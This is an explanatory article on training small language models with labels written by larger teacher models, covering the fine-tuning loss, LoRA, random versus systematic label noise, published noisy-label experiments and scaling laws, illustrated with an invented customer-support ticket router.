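# Fine-tuning small language models on noisy data written by larger models: data size, overfitting and model size

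## How a small model is trained on a larger model's answers

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and models range from a few million parameters to more than a trillion. Large models can do many jobs on request, but every request takes time and money. Small language models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, are cheap and fast but usually need further training to do a particular job well. That training requires examples of the job done correctly, which are slow and expensive for people to write. Developers therefore often have a large model, called the teacher, write or label the examples, called synthetic data, and then train the small model, called the student, on them. Some of the teacher's answers are wrong, and the student trains on those too.

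Suppose a company wants to send each customer-support ticket to one of four teams: billing, technical, account access or general enquiries. It has 10,000 old tickets but no record of which team should have handled them. A large model labels the old tickets, and the company trains a small model on those labels to sort new ones. This example is invented, but similar models exist. *TeleDoCTR* (2026) describes a model for telecommunications support that reads a ticket and writes the name of the team that should take it, although that model was trained on ground-truth labels rather than a larger model's answers.

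### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Nearly all such students start from a model that someone else has pretrained. In pretraining, the developer starts with random parameters and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

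Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a good deal of grammar and many facts but only continues text. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of instructions and responses, produces a model that answers "Paris" instead.

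In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a pretrained model learns to reproduce given answers token by token. SFT is used for instruction tuning and for tasks such as sorting tickets. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while fine-tuning typically takes minutes to hours because the model keeps what it has already learned about language and the new dataset is small.

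SFT works by lowering a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input, yₜ is the t-th token of the answer in the training data, and p is the probability that the model gives to that token after the input and the earlier answer tokens. The sum usually runs over the answer only. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning, writes this out by multiplying the term for every input token by zero. A training example for the router has two lines:

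> Ticket (x): I was charged twice for March.
> Label (y): billing

Suppose the software splits "billing" into "bill" and "ing", and the untrained student gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.9, or about 0.80. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.99, the loss drops to about 0.12.

If the teacher had mislabelled this ticket as "technical", training would raise the probability of "technical" in the same way, because the formula has no term for whether the answer is correct.

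A student can learn more from a teacher by matching its whole probability distribution. If the teacher gave "billing" 55 percent and "technical" 40 percent, the student could learn that the ticket was a close call. But most commercial teachers return text and little else. As van Duijn and colleagues show, the objective then reduces to ordinary SFT on the teacher's text, and a label that narrowly beat the alternative looks the same as one the teacher gave a high probability.

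### Generators and classifiers

The example above treats the student as a text generator, which produces its answer one token at a time. A text classifier such as RoBERTa does not generate text. It is pretrained to fill in hidden words, using the text on both sides of each gap. To turn it into a router, the company adds a new final layer, called a classification head, with one output per team. For each ticket, the head outputs four probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the given label. This is the SFT loss for an answer one step long with four possible values, whereas a generator has to move probability onto the right label from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

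Whether a model gives its label through a classification head or as a generated token seems to make little difference to accuracy. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) found this in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, where they trained models of 400 million parameters to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. In one of their set-ups, training the generator to give a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, while a sentence of equal length with no content did not raise it.

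### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter of the student. The computer must store each parameter's value, its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and some running averages, so training the model takes far more memory than using it.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It freezes each large matrix of weights W and trains two thin matrices beside it, A and B:

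W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds about a million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 1,024 by 16 and A is 16 by 1,024, which makes 32,768 trainable weights, or about 3 percent as many. B normally starts at zero, so the student begins training as an exact copy of the pretrained model. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *LoRA*, cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

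On small and medium datasets, LoRA appears to train the student about as well as full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning data until the dataset exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. LoRA needed a learning rate (the size of each parameter change) about ten times higher, and comparisons that ignore this can mislead. Alderete and colleagues found that full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher than LoRA when the learning rates were fixed in advance. On the model that reads in both directions, the difference disappeared when they used the same search to choose both rates.

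### The pipeline, step by step

The pipeline starts with seed inputs, which for the router are the old tickets. If there are none, people write a few examples by hand. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential version of the pipeline, began with 175 human-written tasks.

The next step is to write the teacher's prompt. *RAILS* (2026), a paper on grouping large collections of text, includes one for a customer-support system. Under that prompt, the model must give every ticket exactly one label and use the reject category only for automated messages, empty tickets and gibberish, not for tickets that are merely short or vague. The router's prompt would name the four teams and define what each handles. If it doesn't specify whether billing or technical handles a customer who cannot download an invoice, the teacher has to choose without guidance, and it may choose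 the same team every time.

The teacher then samples its answers, and a setting called temperature controls how random they are. *Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Settings via Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Kaddour and Liu, 2023) found that a temperature of 0.1 worked best for labelling and 0.8 for generating new examples, which need to be varied.

Many developers filter the answers before training. Simple rules remove duplicates and malformed text, while rejection sampling draws several answers per input and keeps those that pass a check, such as having the correct final number in an arithmetic problem. Simple rules can leave many errors behind. Wang and colleagues removed near-copies and any input that appeared with two different outputs, then had an expert review 200 of the remaining examples. The expert judged 92 percent of the instructions to be valid tasks, but only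 58 percent of the outputs to be correct and acceptable, and only 54 percent of the examples to be sound in every part. The teacher was the original GPT-3, so these figures are a poor guide to the error rate of a teacher from 2026.

The last steps are to train and test the small model, and some developers repeat the whole process in a loop. In *LlamaDuo*, Park, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had commercial models such as GPT-4o produce 300,000 new examples per task from seed examples written by experts. They removed duplicates, low-quality samples and anything that closely resembled the test examples, then fine-tuned students of 2 to 8 billion parameters with a memory-saving form of LoRA. If a student scores below a threshold, the pipeline generates more synthetic data and trains it again. One weakness is that commercial models graded the students, including the model that had written the training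 data, so a student could in principle score higher for resembling its teacher.

### Real inputs and invented inputs

"Synthetic data" can mean real inputs with answers supplied by the teacher, as with the router's old tickets. It can also mean data in which the teacher makes up the inputs too, as when the company asks it for 10,000 plausible tickets with labels.

Kaddour and Liu tried both inventing examples and labelling real text, with a teacher of 20 billion parameters and RoBERTa-Large as the student. On the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, the student got 60.7 percent right when trained on only 125 human-labelled examples. Adding about 2,000 invented examples raised this to 66.8 percent, while adding the same number of real text pairs labelled by the teacher raised it to 83.2 percent. The student reached 86.6 percent on the full set of 2,500 human-labelled examples.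 Labelling real text also did better than inventing examples in most of their other comparisons, though the amounts of data often differed between the two methods.

The reason is not hard to find. When the inputs are real, the main thing that can go wrong is the label. (The old tickets may also be out of date, but that would be just as true if people had labelled them.) Invented inputs can bring in several further problems:

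- The text can be unlike anything a customer would write, or too uniform. Invented tickets may be polite, complete and correctly spelled.
- The mix of classes can be off. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 invent sentences for a grammar-checking task, most of them came out grammatical. They got around this by fixing the label first and asking for an input to match, which balances the classes but creates a new way to fail, since the text may not fit its label.
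- The content can be false. Kaddour and Liu found all the invented examples they inspected to be coherent, but not all of them true.

A company that has real tickets should normally label those first. Invented tickets are most useful where real ones are missing or rare, such as for a product that has not launched yet or a complaint that customers seldom make.

### Why people accept noisy data

The usual reason to train a small model on a larger model's answers is that no other training data is available. Labels are scarce for most narrow tasks, and human labels are expensive. Kaddour and Liu cite earlier work reporting that GPT-3 labels cost 50 to 96 percent less than human ones. *TRACER* (2026), which trains cheap classifiers on the logged answers of large models, calls the large models "labeling engines" whose main value is the training data that each call produces.

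Speed and privacy are also reasons to train a small model. The classifier in *ComplianceGate* (2026) assigns a query to one of six classes in under 10 milliseconds and runs inside a private network. Park and colleagues note that a local model works offline, does not change when a provider updates its service, and keeps sensitive text on site. The privacy gain is only partial if an outside teacher model has to process the old tickets first. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the terms of most commercial model services forbid using their outputs to train competing models, so the teacher's licence needs checking before work begins.

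*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports that DistilBERT, a small classifier, sorted 87.7 percent of test tickets correctly, compared with 47.7 percent for the best larger model working from a prompt alone. The comparison favours DistilBERT, which had trained on 33,486 labelled tickets. The prompted models got at most 24 examples and a list of category names without definitions, some as vague as "Miscellaneous". A linear classifier over weighted word counts, a much older method, scored 86.3 percent, so most of the advantage came from the labelled tickets and very little from the choice of small model.

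### Training, validation and test sets

Before training, a developer splits the data into three sets. The student learns from the training set. The developer uses the validation set to make choices such as the learning rate and when to stop training. The test set is used only at the end, because tuning choices to a set of examples inflates the score on that set.

The three sets must not overlap, but sometimes they do. Alderete and colleagues audited a public safety dataset and found that 219 of its 1,964 test rows repeated a prompt from the training set, 34 of them with a different label.

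The ticket router's 10,000 tickets might split into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The teacher labels the training and validation tickets. Support staff agree on the right team for each test ticket by hand, and their labels are called gold labels. If the teacher is right nine times in ten, about 800 training labels and 100 validation labels are wrong. These errors, called label noise, may be scattered at random or concentrated on particular kinds of ticket. Validation accuracy measures agreement with the teacher, so gold labels are needed to measure how often the router is right. A router that copied the teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would score 100 percent on validation and about 90 percent on the test, while a router that was always right would score only about 90 percent on validation.

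Overfitting, in the textbook sense, means that a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new examples from the same source. An overfitted router might have learned that one customer's order number means "billing". People usually detect this by computing the loss on the training and validation sets after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. Both losses fall at first. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise, the student has begun to learn details that don't help on new examples. The standard remedy is to keep the version with the lowest validation loss. People also use the word for several other failures, and not all of them show up in the validation loss.

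Training loss alone cannot detect any of this. Hugging Face's *Fine-tune a SmolLM on domain-specific synthetic data from a LLM* (2025), a tutorial from the company's community pages, fine-tunes a student of 360 million parameters on 5,000 synthetic examples. It shows how easy the process has become, with a few hours needed to generate the data and about half an hour to train. It uses no validation set. The training loss falls from 1.45 to 1.35, and the tutorial presents this as a sign that the model is generalising well. The model may have been, but the training loss would also have fallen if it had been memorising its examples, including any errors.

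## How the teacher's errors reach the student

If a teacher labels 80 percent of tickets correctly, a student trained on those labels may be right almost always, or it may be right less often than the teacher. Much depends on whether the teacher's errors follow a pattern that the student can learn.

### Random and systematic noise

Random noise is errors unrelated to an example's content, while systematic noise is errors that recur on the same kinds of input. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) traces random errors to causes such as ambiguous text and the randomness of sampling. Its examples of systematic error include a model that consistently misclassifies certain topics or does worse on certain styles of writing. For the router, a stray label caused by a high temperature setting is random noise. The noise is systematic if the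 teacher labels every ticket about being unable to download an invoice as billing when the support staff agree that these tickets belong with technical.

In practice, whether the teacher's errors act like random ones depends on whether the student can predict them. At a temperature of zero, a teacher normally gives the same ticket the same label every time, so its errors are almost never due to chance. But if the mislabelled tickets have nothing in common, the student can't predict which ones they are, and the errors affect it much as random ones would.

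Researchers often describe label noise with a noise transition matrix, T. In the form used by Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, the entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i receives label j:

Tᵢⱼ = P(label = j | true class = i)

The diagonal entries are the chances of a correct label, and each row adds up to one. The simplest case is uniform noise. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, define this as noise with a single error rate for all examples and with the wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes. For four teams and an error rate of 20 percent, the matrix is:

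| True team | Billing | Technical | Account access | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.80 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Technical | 0.067 | 0.80 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Account access | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.80 | 0.067 |
| General | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.80 |

The rows can also differ from one another. Suppose half of all tickets are technical, and the teacher labels 40 percent of those "billing" but makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is still 20 percent, and the technical row is now 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0.

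That row doesn't show which technical tickets the teacher mislabelled. The matrix is the same whether those errors were random or fell on every invoice-download ticket and no others. If the errors were random, "technical" is still the most common label for every kind of technical ticket, so a good student learns to use it. If they all fell on invoice-download tickets, a good student learns to label those tickets "billing".

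Telling these cases apart requires error probabilities that depend on the ticket itself as well as on its true class. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys several noise models of this kind. In one of them, Massart noise, the error rate varies from input to input but always stays below one half. A teacher model may exceed that limit because, as Diochnos points out, labels from a previously trained model can be wrong more than half the time on some inputs.

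### Why random errors can cancel out

Consider a large group of similar tickets that all belong with billing. Under uniform noise with error rate e and k classes, a share 1 − e of them carry the label "billing", and each of the other labels appears on a share e/(k − 1). "Billing" remains the most common label as long as

1 − e > e/(k − 1), which simplifies to e < (k − 1)/k.

The limit is 50 percent for two classes and 75 percent for the router's four. At exactly 75 percent, each team's name appears on a quarter of the tickets and the labels carry no information. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same noise as a process that, with probability r, throws away the label and draws a new one uniformly from all k classes. Some of the new labels are right by chance, so the error rate is r(k − 1)/k. Even if the process redraws every label,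 the error rate only reaches (k − 1)/k.

The argument also works for tickets that are hard to place. If a ticket's correct label is "billing" with probability p, uniform noise changes that to

e/(k − 1) + (1 − ek/(k − 1)) p.

The same formula applies to every team, so the noise squeezes the probabilities together without changing their order.

The errors do change the student's confidence. SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) explains that with unlimited data, losses of this type lead the student to learn the noisy probabilities rather than the clean ones. At 20 percent noise, the router would pick the right team for a clear billing ticket but give that team a probability of 80 percent. If the company had staff check every ticket for which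 the router's highest probability was below 90 percent, they would have to check all the tickets.

Ghosh and colleagues proved a stronger result for "symmetric" losses, whose values over all possible labels sum to a constant. With these losses, uniform noise below the (k − 1)/k limit doesn't change which student is best, even if the student is too simple to match the noisy probabilities. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, so the argument above applies only to an SFT student flexible enough to fit those probabilities.

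Real students can come close to the limit. Zhu and colleagues trained BERT, a text classifier similar to RoBERTa, to sort news articles into four categories. When they replaced 70 percent of the training labels with random wrong ones, test accuracy fell by only about 10 percent. However, they had 108,000 training articles and stopped training before BERT began to memorise the wrong labels.

### What random errors cost

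Random errors cancel out only if there is enough data. In the two-class case, suppose a student is truly wrong on a share R of inputs. If someone grades it with labels that are randomly wrong at rate e, the share marked wrong will be

e + (1 − 2e)R.

Diochnos derives this by adding the cases where only the student is wrong to those where only the label is wrong. With clean labels, a perfect student has no answers marked wrong, and a student with a 10 percent error rate has 10 percent marked wrong. When 40 percent of the labels are wrong, the figures are 40 and 42 percent. The better student still scores higher, but being sure of the difference takes many more examples.

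The noise multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e, and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the data requirement grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². A task that needed 1,000 clean examples would need about 1,600 at 10 percent noise, 2,800 at 20 percent, 6,300 at 30 percent and 25,000 at 40 percent.

The exact statement, which Diochnos credits to Angluin and Laird, is that the following number of examples is enough:

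m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²)

Here |H| is the number of rules the learner chooses between, one of which is exactly right, ε is the error rate it must stay below, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The formula is not much use for working out how many tickets to label, because it doesn't account for what a student has learned in pretraining. The noise factor is harder to avoid, since *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor that holds even for learners that run on quantum computers. Noise does somewhat less harm with four classes than with two, because the wrong labels are split among three classes.

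### The router with a teacher that is right 80 percent of the time

Imagine an ideal student with unlimited tickets labelled by the teacher. For each kind of ticket, it picks the label that the teacher uses most often. Its accuracy depends on where the teacher's errors fall, even though the teacher is right 80 percent of the time in every row of this table:

| Where the teacher errs | Student's score on gold labels | Student's score on the teacher's labels |
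|---|---|---|
| At random, on 20% of all tickets | 100% | 80% |
| On every invoice-download ticket (20% of all tickets) | 80% | 100% |
| On one kind of ticket (10% of all tickets), plus another 10% at random | 90% | 90% |
| 60% of the time on one kind of ticket (a third of all tickets) | 67% | 87% |

Suppose the teacher mislabels 20 percent of tickets. If the errors are random, the student learns the correct labels because they outnumber the errors. It is then always right, but scores only 80 percent against the teacher's labels. If all the errors are on tickets about invoice downloads, the student copies every one and scores 100 percent against the teacher's labels. If half the errors are of each kind, the student scores 90 percent against both the gold labels and the teacher's labels, but on different tickets. It loses marks against the gold labels where it copied the teacher's errors,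 and against the teacher's labels where it was right and the teacher made a random error.

The last row shows that a student can do worse than its teacher. The correct label for a third of the tickets is "technical", but the teacher labels them "billing" 60 percent of the time and "technical" the other 40 percent. The student learns to label them all "billing" and gets every one wrong. Diochnos analyzes an attacker who exploits this effect by flipping just over half the labels in chosen regions of the input. To make a learner fail on a given share of inputs, the attacker needs to corrupt only slightly more than half that share of the labels.

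Scores on the teacher's labels are still useful if the company has checked a sample of those labels by hand. If the teacher is right on 80 percent of tickets and the student agrees with it on 95 percent, the student repeats the teacher's mistake on at least 15 percent of them.

### Which kind of error do real teachers make?

The available evidence suggests that much of the noise is systematic. Besides testing randomly flipped labels, Zhu and colleagues trained BERT to classify Hausa news by topic, using labels that came from simple rules. One rule assigned the topic "Africa" using a list of African countries and their capitals. About half the labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35 percent compared with training on clean labels. Some of the difference from the random-noise result may be due to data size, as there were only 2,045 Hausa training examples, but the training losses also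 differed. When training stopped, wrong labels had visibly higher losses than right ones if the errors were random, but the two overlapped much more if the labels came from rules. This suggests that BERT was learning the rules' mistakes about as readily as their correct answers.

Those labels came from word lists rather than a language model. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) tested language models with 120 and 235 billion parameters as teachers. The task was to find names in text and classify them by type. The paper reports F1, which combines the share of a model's finds that are correct with the share of the true names that it finds. On the OntoNotes dataset, the prompted teacher scored 66.2, a student trained on its labels scored 65.5, and the same student trained on clean labels scored 82.0.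 Across four datasets, the student trained on the teacher's labels scored within about 3 points of the teacher and 9 to 17 points below the student trained on clean labels. If most of the errors had been random, the student should have scored well above its teacher.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also found that 79 percent of the names the student missed were in places where the teacher had made an error too. The figure was 81 percent for names with the wrong start or end, 63 percent for invented names and 55 percent for names of the wrong type. These figures probably overstate how many errors the student inherited, because some sentences are difficult for any model. A student trained on clean labels would also make some errors in those sentences, and the analysis doesn't subtract them.

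### Splitting the error in two

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express the student's expected error as a sum:

E[KL(P ‖ P̂)] ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

P is the true distribution of labels given a text, P_S is the teacher's distribution, and P̂ is the student's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. E is an average over the training sets that the teacher could have labelled. The first term on the right is the teacher's distance from the truth, which more teacher-labelled data does not reduce. The second is estimation error, the student's distance from the teacher, which normally shrinks as the data grows.

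The formula assumes that the training texts come from the same source as the texts the student will later process, which is reasonable for old tickets but less so for invented ones. The formula is also an approximation, which Lu and Smith take from earlier work by Heskes. Divergences don't generally add up this way, and the exact expression has a third term, which is zero if students trained on different samples would, on average, reproduce the teacher's probabilities. But a student's probabilities may shift from the teacher's toward the true ones, perhaps because it learned something about invoice problems in pretraining. The third term is then negative, and the student's error is smaller than the formula implies.

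The formula also measures the student's probabilities rather than its accuracy. For the router with 20 percent random noise, the first term on a clear-cut ticket is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, however much data is added, yet the ideal student still picks the right team every time. A permanent first term lowers accuracy only where the teacher's errors are concentrated enough to make a wrong label the most probable one.

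### Gold labels against a teacher's labels

Lu and Smith tested this with RoBERTa-base as the student and the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 as teachers. They used four datasets: IMDB film reviews (positive or negative), product listings in four categories, sentences from party manifestos (about the past, present or future), and tweets (hate speech, offensive or neither). For each dataset, they trained the student on up to 5,000 examples with gold labels and then with each teacher's labels, and ran each setup five times. The table gives average accuracy, average macro-F1 (which counts every class equally, however rare), and the share of test examples that got the same prediction in all five runs.

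| Dataset | Training labels | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) | Same in all five runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Gold | 93.8 | 93.8 | 90.0 |
| | 3B teacher | 93.3 | 93.3 | 89.7 |
| | 7B teacher | 93.0 | 92.9 | 86.6 |
| Products | Gold | 96.3 | 96.2 | 95.2 |
| | 3B teacher | 66.1 | 66.6 | 70.1 |
| | 7B teacher | 92.7 | 92.9 | 69.4 |
| Manifestos | Gold | 83.6 | 79.4 | 82.0 |
| | 3B teacher | 66.0 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
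| | 7B teacher | 71.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 |
| Tweets | Gold | 91.1 | 75.2 | 88.5 |
| | 3B teacher | 86.9 | 65.2 | 47.4 |
| | 7B teacher | 83.9 | 56.5 | 77.5 |

On film reviews, the teachers' labels worked nearly as well as gold labels. On the product task, which most resembles the router, the student's accuracy fell by 30 points with the 3B teacher's labels and by 3.5 points with the 7B teacher's. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the teachers themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of each drop came from the student copying its teacher's errors.

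The student did worst on rare classes. On manifestos, the student trained on the 3B teacher's labels had an accuracy of 66 percent but a macro-F1 of only 42. Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that teacher and student were both consistently weak on the less common classes. A company can easily miss this kind of failure. If 3 percent of tickets concern account access and the router never recognises them, its overall accuracy can still be 97 percent.

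Lu and Smith also report that scores levelled off earlier with the teachers' labels than with gold labels. They attribute this to systematic errors, which fits the first term of their formula. The evidence is fairly weak, since their own curves stop at 5,000 examples and they take a longer one from another study.

The instability between runs is more surprising. With gold labels, 82 percent of the manifesto sentences got the same prediction in all five runs, compared with 30 percent with the 7B teacher's labels. On the tweets, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs rose from 0.2 points with gold labels to 5.3 with the 7B teacher's. Lu and Smith suggest that the teacher's distance from the truth amplifies the estimation error, but they acknowledge they have not shown this rigorously, and nothing in the formula connects the two terms. A simpler explanation is that noise narrows the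 top label's lead, so small differences between runs can change the prediction.

The manifesto row for the 3B teacher's labels may be unreliable. All five runs had the same accuracy to two decimal places although half the predictions changed between runs, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The teachers were also small models from 2024, and Lu and Smith accept that better teachers will make the problem less pressing. Their attempts to filter out the worst labels had mixed results.

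### Wrong answers, typing errors and grammar errors

Mistakes in the input do far less damage than mistakes in the answer. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the two in three older models: GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. The tasks were classifying reviews as positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. The first two tasks each had 10,000 training examples, and translation had 20,000.

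The experimenters corrupted 20, 30 or 40 percent of the training examples in one of three ways. In a "label flip", they left the input alone and replaced the answer with the opposite sentiment, an answer taken from elsewhere in the training data or an unrelated French sentence. For typing errors, they altered single characters in about 10 percent of the words in the input. For grammar errors, they swapped pairs such as "is" and "are" or "a" and "an". All the test examples were clean. These are the results for label flips:

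| Task and measure | Model | Clean | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions (F1) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
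| | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Label flips lowered BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference, in 26 of the 27 comparisons with clean training. With typing and grammar errors, nearly all the scores stayed within 3 points of the clean result, and some were slightly higher. A misspelled review with the right label still trains the student to give that label, because the SFT loss covers only the answer. Customers' spelling therefore matters much less to the company than the teacher's mistakes.

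An appendix shows that GPT-2's 75.5 percent on sentiment in the table came from flipping the labels of reviews selected for their influence on training. When the experimenters chose the 40 percent at random, GPT-2 scored 82.3 percent. Some loss is expected even with random flips, because by the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, 10,000 reviews with 40 percent random noise are worth only about 400 clean ones.

### How much one run can show

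Some of the numbers in the table are hard to explain as effects of noise. On question answering, Llama-2 scores 79 at 20 percent noise, 52 at 30 percent and 74 at 40 percent. On sentiment, it does better with 30 percent of the labels flipped than with none, though there is no obvious reason why wrong labels would help.

The most likely explanation is variation between runs. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. When Llama-2 was retrained on sentiment at 40 percent noise with three more seeds, it scored 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 percent. With the same three seeds on clean data, it scored between 94.0 and 94.5 percent. The worst noisy run scored far below the 50 percent or so expected from guessing. Since an answer counted as correct only if it matched the label, the model may have been producing something other than "positive" or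 "negative", or it may have learned to reverse them.

The question-answering runs were not repeated, so the dip at 30 percent could easily be one bad run. With typing errors, GPT-2's question-answering score stays near 35 at the lower noise levels and then jumps to 44 at 40 percent, which could just as easily be one unusual run. The study's comparisons between models rest on equally few runs, so they are weak evidence about which model size is most robust to noise.

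Changing the random seed can also cause such swings. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large on standard benchmarks with five seeds and no added errors. On average, two runs agreed on 98 percent of predictions in a sentiment task, but only 68 percent on COPA, a small test of reasoning about causes. A company that sees its router's accuracy change after relabelling its tickets should therefore train it several times on each set of labels before attributing the change to the new labels.

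## How much synthetic data helps, and where the gains stop

More teacher-labelled data usually brings a student closer to its teacher, but each addition helps less than the last. A company that has paid for 1,000 labels will want to know how much another 1,000 would help, and how much error would remain no matter how many it bought.

### The rectified scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of training data, the number of parameters or both. For a model of fixed size, the usual pretraining law in its simplest form is L(D) = B/D^β + E. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, found that it fits fine-tuning poorly, because a pretrained model already knows something about the task. Their rectified scaling law adds a term for this head start:

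L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

L(D) is the model's loss on held-out examples after fine-tuning on D examples. The other letters are constants, which researchers estimate from several training runs:

- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.
- D_l is the "pre-learned data size", which measures how much of the task the model picked up in pretraining.
- β controls how quickly more data closes the gap to the floor.
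- B sets the size of that gap. With no fine-tuning data at all, the loss is B/D_l + E.

The law has the same shape if L is an error rate. Suppose that for the ticket router B = 6, D_l = 10, β = 0.5 and E = 0.10. These numbers are invented, but they show how the terms work together:

| Training tickets | Sent to the wrong team (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 |
| 25 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 40.0 |
| 400 | 30.0 |
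| 1,600 | 22.0 |
| 6,400 | 16.7 |
| 25,600 | 13.5 |
| 102,400 | 11.8 |

The first 100 tickets reduce the error by 30 percentage points. The last step in the table adds nearly 77,000 tickets and reduces it by another 1.7 points. The error never falls below 10 percent, however many tickets are used.

Lin and colleagues tested the law on 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on translation, summarisation and general instructions, with 200 to 1.6 million examples. The law's average fitting error was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older formula, which had the same number of constants. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the older formula's curve can only flatten as data grows, whereas real fine-tuning curves start shallow and then steepen. The router's curve also steepens, since going from one ticket to four removes only 4.5 points, while going from 25 to 100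 removes 10. In a pilot with a few dozen examples, error can therefore seem to have levelled off before its steeper fall begins.

The training and test examples in those experiments came from the same existing datasets, so E reflected the difficulty of the task and the limits of the model. For a router trained on a teacher's labels and tested on gold labels, E also includes the teacher's systematic errors. If half of the router's 10 percent floor came from mislabelled invoice-download tickets, correcting those labels would eventually remove five percentage points of error, while going from 6,400 to 25,600 tickets removes about three.

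### Extending the law to synthetic data

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, applied the law to synthetic maths problems. They collected about 520,000 maths documents from the web, then had one large model write questions based on them and another, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, write the answers, which nobody checked. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on up to 7.4 million examples and measured their error rates on MATH, a set of maths problems at five levels of difficulty. Curves fitted to the results from smaller datasets correctly predicted the error rates of the 3B and 8B models on the largest one.

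Accuracy on MATH was still rising with the full dataset. Between 3.2 and 7.4 million examples, it rose from 32.9 to 37.4 percent for the 1B student, from 54.3 to 60.0 for the 3B and from 66.1 to 71.3 for the 8B.

The paper's best-known result, that gains level off at around 300 billion tokens, is an extrapolation from training sets of at most 4.5 billion tokens, about 67 times smaller. The same fitted curves predict that at 4 trillion tokens the 3B student will score 84.4 percent and the 8B student 83.2. It seems unlikely that the smaller model would end up better at maths. More likely, the floor E is estimated poorly because the data never gets near it. The claim that the 8B student needs only a quarter as much data as the 3B to reach its peak depends on the same curves.

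### More answers to the same questions

Qin and colleagues enlarged their dataset mostly by adding questions. A company with a fixed set of inputs can instead ask the teacher to answer each one several times. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *When Does Generating More Help?* They kept the questions and the teacher fixed, varying only the number of answers per question, r, from 1 to 32.

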